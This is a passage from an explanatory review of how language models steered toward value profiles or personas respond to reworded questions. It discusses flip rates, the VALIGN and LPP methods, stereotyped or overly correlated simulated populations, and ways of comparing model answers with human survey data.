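| No intervention | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to be objective | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Appeal to values in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

Two unrelated sets of answers to a two-way choice would differ about 50% of the time, so a flip rate of about 50% may mean that the instruction to be objective changed the decisions. The paper attributes part of the increase to a shift in the models' base answers. The increase therefore does not show that asking for objectivity makes a model twice as easy to sway.

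The appeal to values did nearly as well as the full method for Qwen but had almost no effect on Mistral. This may be because it mainly prevented flips with small shifts, and Mistral had few of those to begin with. In Qwen, small-shift flips fell from 10.8% to 0.5% of decisions under value emphasis, while flips with large shifts stayed at about 37%. The instruction seems to have settled nearly tied decisions without preventing flips from larger shifts, as a modest increase in the margin would. The same kind of instruction helped much less, and often made the flip rate worse, when the researchers placed it directly before or after the case.

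They also removed each part of VALIGN in turn, testing only Llama. Without the text anchor, the flip rate rose from 12.8% to 23.7% for value emphasis, from 13.3% to 39.0% for time horizon and from 13.4% to 31.1% for vividness. For time horizon and vividness, changing the activations without the text produced more flips than no intervention. Removing the value vector but keeping the text raised the rate for value emphasis to 28.7% and slightly lowered the other two.

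This result doesn't prove that a strong value profile makes a model steadier. The anchor refers to the model's own values rather than an assigned profile, so it reinforces the default stance, which is easier than steering against it. The anchor also includes an instruction to disregard presentation, which could reduce flips even if the mention of values had no effect. Finally, the researchers measured the benefit on framing changes. The result could be quite different for paraphrases with an assigned profile that conflicts with the model's default.

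### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples, can steer a model without a profile in the prompt. Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned left-leaning models on about 2,000 examples of right-wing preferences and repeated their test. Of the stances that had been unstable, 57.8% of the left-wing ones and 61.1% of the right-wing ones became stable and right-wing. The two rates were similar, as one would expect if both kinds of unstable stance were close to an even split. Stable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones much less often.

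The training did not make every answer more stable. Llama 3.1 8B's answers showed no stable stance on 7 of the 19 topics, either before or after training. As with prompts, training that is too weak for the topic can leave the model without a stable stance.

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to rephrased prompts. They trained models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labeled with a personality profile. The models completed a questionnaire as each of 32 personality types, one for each combination of high and low scores on five traits, with three versions of the prompt. On a five-point scale, the variance of the answers fell from 1.52–1.91 before training to 1.19–1.46 after it.

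These numbers do not support the claim. The researchers calculated the variance across the 32 personality types within each version of the prompt, so it measures how much the answers differ between personalities, not between phrasings. A model that gave every personality the same answers would have a variance of zero, so the fall after training could mean that the models had become less responsive to the profile. Their accuracy gives no reason to think otherwise, since none of the main models matched all five traits for more than 3 of the 32 types, and the only one that matched 3 was Gemma 7B before any training. The three prompts also used different answer scales, so they were not strict paraphrases. A better test would compare the answers for one personality across several phrasings, before and after training.

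Matching the strength of the two methods is also hard. In *Personascope: Measuring How Deeply LLMs Adopt Personas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4.1 took on the persona of the fictional villain Voldemort through a prompt, examples or fine-tuning. It gave similar answers in each case when asked who it was, but its answers differed substantially when it was asked about behavior, such as how a leader could silence critical journalists. A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning would therefore first match how far the two methods shift the answers to the test questions, then compare their flip rates.

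## When a stable answer is still the wrong answer

Suppose a model is prompted to play someone who puts tradition first, and it calls euthanasia acceptable under all ten wordings of the question. Its flip rate is zero, but most people with that profile might disagree with that answer.

A large share of simulated people can be stable and still express the wrong values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) based about 1,200 personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. Each profile placed a persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Gemini 3 Flash judged which values each persona expressed. Under the stricter of two criteria, the first two conversations matched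 the profile for only 44% of personas played by GPT-4o, 45% of those played by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% of those played by Gemma 4 E4B. Yet only 1.9% to 6.4% of personas moved away from their starting positions over an average of six conversations, so a test of stability alone would have rated all three models highly.

The failure rates are approximate because they depend on the judge. The topics may also have raised them, since the most common shift was from a balanced position toward survival values, and conversations about unemployment benefits or crop prices naturally focus on economic security.

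### How stable answers go wrong

Some answers are stable because the profile has no effect on them. An experimenter can detect this by giving the model the opposite profile and checking whether the answers change. A profile can also lose its effect during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models' personality scores moved away from those of the assigned persona and toward those of the same model with no persona, particularly when the dialogue involved a task. An experimenter who plans to use a profile in long conversations should therefore run this check late in a conversation as well as at the start.

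A model that refuses every wording, or always replies that there are good arguments on both sides, will also never flip. Such a model gives a larger share of neutral answers and refusals than people with the profile would. Atif and colleagues also used a lenient criterion that accepted a balanced position as compatible with either end of a scale. This raised the share of faithful personas from 44% to 53% for GPT-4o, but only from 45% to 48% for Gemini, so most of the failures had another cause. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines whether persona prompts cause needless refusals, and compares prompts that leave the model free to decline with prompts that partly or fully force an answer. The same comparison would show whether a model is stable across paraphrases only because it can decline.

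Ratings at the end of a scale can also hide the effect of wording, because they have little room to move. One sign of this is that "slightly values tradition" and "strongly values tradition" produce the same extreme rating. The problem probably comes more from profiles that stress a value than from a general tendency of models to give extreme ratings. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires using the demographic profiles of Lithuanian employees. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often, although the prompt told them to use the full range.

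A stereotype is harder to detect because a stereotyped persona may take the right side on most questions. In the Lithuanian study, 23 of the 31 retested models repeated their answers at least as reliably as a published benchmark for people. Yet a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from real ones almost perfectly. The models did not generally exaggerate the differences between groups. Changing a persona from manager to non-manager, or the reverse, shifted answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 that separated the real groups. But the models' answers varied too little from question to question, and scales meant to measure different things overlapped too much. Detecting a stereotype therefore requires comparing answers across several questions and several personas.

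### Simulated voters who follow the party line

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-6.1 Sol the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American opinion surveys, then asked the models the same survey questions. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those in the human samples. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it did in people's. The simulated respondents mostly took their party's position on every issue, while real people often form opinions issue by issue.

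GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on all of these measures, and its answers were at least as repeatable as people's. It answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made the answers more consistent with each other. Even so, its results show how a model could score very well on a stability test while producing a population unlike the real one.

The usual remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or add a life story. On Qwen, these weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each persona's answers more random. One of the surveys had questioned most of its respondents again after ten days, which provided a human benchmark for repeat reliability, the correlation between two answers from the same respondent to the same question. With the remedies, the repeat reliability of Qwen's personas was only 33% to 59% of the human benchmark.

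Randomness lowers correlations even if the underlying opinions stay just as closely linked. If the stable parts of two opinions have a correlation of c, and the answers have reliabilities of r₁ and r₂, then

observed correlation = c√(r₁r₂)

With c = 0.6 and both reliabilities at 0.4, the observed correlation is only 0.24. A simulated population's opinions can therefore look about as weakly correlated as real people's because its members keep changing their answers.

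The researchers confirmed this by "sharpening" each persona's answer probabilities, which means raising them to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to one. With τ = 0.15, the setting they chose for their own method, a 60/40 split between two answers becomes 94/6, and the chance that two draws disagree falls from 48% to about 12%. Sharpening makes the answer more stable whether or not it is right, so if the 60% answer is wrong for that persona, the model now gives it 94% of the time. For most of the standard personas on Qwen, sharpening also brought back the excessive correlations.

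### Giving each persona its own stable opinions

Bang and colleagues propose Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), a method that gives simulated people lasting differences from others in their party. It makes three additions to each persona's demographic description, drawn at random without using the real respondent's answers.

- A level of interest in politics, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
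- The importance of six values, including tradition, security and self-direction, each described as "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important.
- Deviations from the party line, such as being noticeably more conservative on taxes than most people who share the persona's general politics. Highly interested personas have none, and those with little interest in politics have many.

The researchers then sharpen the answers and adjust them so that the percentages within each party match those in a separate part of the human sample. They make the same adjustment to the other methods. The table gives results for Qwen on the survey with the ten-day retest. Correlation error measures how far the full set of correlations between answers is from the human set. Chance differences alone produce an error of 1.10 between two samples of real people.

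| Personas | Correlation error | Repeat reliability (people = 1) | Correlation between unrelated issues (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| With a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| With a life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Demographic description, strongly sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Life story, strongly sharpened | 2.29 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
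| LPP | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The life story has a slightly lower correlation error than LPP, although the difference is within sampling error. But its personas answer less than half as reliably as people. When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human reliability, LPP had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of survey and open model, though its lead in one of them was far from certain. LPP did less well on GPT-6.1 Sol, whose probabilities were not available for sharpening. After the adjustment by party, its error there was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for telling the model that people hold mixed views. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each deviation to every question on a topic, which made the answers to those questions too strongly correlated.

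Bang and colleagues also ran a retest with reworded questions and unchanged persona text, which is close to the missing experiment on value profiles and paraphrases. With the settings chosen for each method, LPP reached 83% of human reliability on Qwen, compared with 32% to 44% for the other methods. On Gemma, it reached 101%, compared with 37% to 89%.

These figures can't be used as a flip rate, because the researchers adjusted the answers to each wording separately to match the same human percentages. That adjustment would remove much of any shift a wording caused in all personas together. The figures also don't show that values made the answers stable. Without sharpening, LPP's reliability on Qwen in the ordinary retest fell from 0.95 to 0.54. Removing the six values raised the correlation error from 1.68 to 1.78 on Qwen but lowered it from 1.84 to 1.74 on Gemma. The deviations mattered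 more, and they come close to telling the model what to answer. When the researchers stated deviations on only three of the five topics, correlations involving the other two were no more realistic on Qwen than with a demographic description alone.

### Questionnaires that reveal what they measure

A persona can also look faithful on a questionnaire but not elsewhere. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared standard values questionnaires with realistic requests for advice, opinions and ideas. Models recognized what was being measured much more easily in the questionnaires than in the realistic requests. When asked whether a questionnaire item measured a particular value, they scored an average of about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for the realistic requests was only 0.10.

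In one study, researchers gave seven open models demographic personas, such as a right-wing person or someone over 80, and compared the resulting shifts in values with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, 62 of 80 shifts went in the same direction as the human difference. They were also about three times as large as the human differences, which suggests that the personas were caricatures.

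For the realistic test, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to 520 prepared responses to 104 real queries, instead of letting the models write freely. An earlier study had identified which responses appealed to people with particular values. On this test, only 40 of the 80 shifts matched the human direction, as expected by chance. The left-wing persona shifted broadly in the human direction on both tests, while the right-wing persona did so on the questionnaire but shifted the opposite way on the prepared responses.

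Song and colleagues conclude that the personas left these probabilities unchanged, but their own figures show a shift about half as large as the one on the questionnaires. The shift had no consistent relation to the human pattern. A persona may also change a model's style, making a polished response less probable whatever values it expresses. The personas were only demographic labels, so a profile that states the values might carry over better.

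The finding matters for paraphrase tests because a question that makes clear which value it measures usually still does so after rewording. If ten versions of an item all mention respect for tradition, a model playing a traditional person can recognize the value each time and agree. Its flip rate might be much higher on a question about whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, where respect for tradition is relevant but not mentioned. Experimenters should therefore include questions like this.

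### Whether a persona's values fit together

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persona's values relate to one another as people's do. In Schwartz's circle of values, someone who cares strongly about obeying rules is likely to care about security too, and less likely to seek excitement. A model that raises only the value named in the prompt would follow the prompt literally but would not resemble a person who holds that value.

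The "Value Anchor" prompt adds one sentence to a 57-item questionnaire, such as "Answer as a person that is obeying all rules and laws". The phrase after "that is" varies and comes from a different questionnaire, so it doesn't repeat the items. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, answered 300 times with each of five types of prompt. For each type, the researchers calculated the correlations among 19 values, turned them into a two-dimensional map and measured its distance from a map based on 53,472 people.

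This distance was 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchoring and 0.42 to 0.92 with no persona. Anchoring also usually did better than names, demographic details and invented personas, but at a temperature of 0.7, an invented persona did equally well for GPT-4 and demographic details did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B. The anchored value generally received the highest score, and other values scored lower the farther they were from it around the circle.

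One short sentence was therefore enough for these models to fill in much of a plausible value system. This is limited evidence of fidelity, because the items are of the transparent kind that Song and colleagues criticize and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The maps also mainly compare how the values are arranged, so a population could have its values in the right order around the circle even if every person in it were too single-minded.

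### How much change is right

There is a reasonable case against treating every flip as an error, because people change their answers too. In the ten-day retest that Bang and colleagues used, 8.1% of answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. For a realistic simulation, Qwen's personas with the usual remedies switched too often, in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, and LPP personas on Gemma switched too seldom, in only 0.4%. A profile may also leave a question open. People who put tradition first disagree about nuclear energy, so a model that sometimes supports it and sometimes opposes it may represent them better than one that always gives the same answer.

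These are good reasons not to demand a flip rate of zero, but they don't justify sensitivity to wording. The people in the retest changed their answers when the question stayed the same, so their 8.1% is comparable to a model's noise floor. Some of it probably reflects careless answers more than changes of mind. Similarly, an open question justifies variation between runs, but not a split that depends on the wording.

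The right answer also depends on whether the prompt represents a group or one person. A divided group should produce divided answers, but an individual usually has a view even when their general outlook doesn't determine it. In the same retest, political independents were no less consistent than strong partisans. A simulation of individuals should therefore include some traditional personas who support nuclear power and others who oppose it, and each should mostly keep the same view.

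A persona's answer should change with the wording when people who fit its profile react to the same change, as they might when "assisted dying" becomes "assisted suicide", and it should change by a similar amount. One of the surveys used by Bang and colleagues included an experiment with different news frames, which shifted people's support for the relevant spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's personas were right to shift too, but they shifted several times too much, by 0.64 for the demographic personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the LPP personas.

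### Judging a result

A paraphrase test of a steered model needs three results side by side: the flip rate compared with the noise floor, the movement toward the profile, and the agreement with human evidence. Wu and Bodhwani give a formula that links the last two:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_v, P_H)

P₀ is the distribution of the model's answers without a profile, P_v is the distribution with profile v, and P_H is the distribution among people who have that profile. D measures the distance between two distributions. With only two stances, it can be the difference in the percentage of yes answers. A positive Δ means that the profile brought the model's answers closer to those people's answers. The second distance, D(P_v, P_H), is the gap that remains.

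Suppose a survey finds that 30% of people who put tradition first consider euthanasia morally acceptable. Two models each answer yes 70% of the time by default. The experimenter gives both the tradition profile and asks the question in two wordings.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the first wording | 34% | 74% |
| Yes to the second wording | 26% | 66% |
| Flip rate between single answers | 42.3% | 42.3% |
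| Noise floor | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Movement toward the human figure (Δ) | 40 points | 0 points |
| Remaining gap | 0 points | 40 points |

Δ and the remaining gap use each model's average over the two wordings. The models are equally sensitive to wording, because changing it shifts both by 8 points and adds only 0.6 points to the flip rate. But Model A's answers match those of the people it represents, while the profile has no effect on Model B's answers.

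Suppose a third model always says no under the tradition profile. Its flip rate is zero, so it would rank first for stability. The profile moved its answers by 70 points, more than for either of the other models, but they overshot the human figure and ended up only 10 points closer to it. Three in ten people in the group accept euthanasia, while the model portrays a group in which nobody does.

The human figure has to come from people who hold the profile's values. With 200 respondents, a result of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so smaller differences between models mean little.

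Researchers should keep the results for each profile separate, because errors can cancel out when results are combined. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps these percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Matching the percentages for each group is not enough either. After adjustment, the personas in the study by Bang and colleagues matched the human percentages within each party, but many still held opinions that were too closely linked. Experimenters who want to simulate individuals should also check whether answers to different questions correlate as they do among people.

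Often no one has surveyed people who fit the persona's profile. The experimenter can then report that the model's answers are stable across paraphrases and move in the expected direction, but has no basis for calling them faithful.
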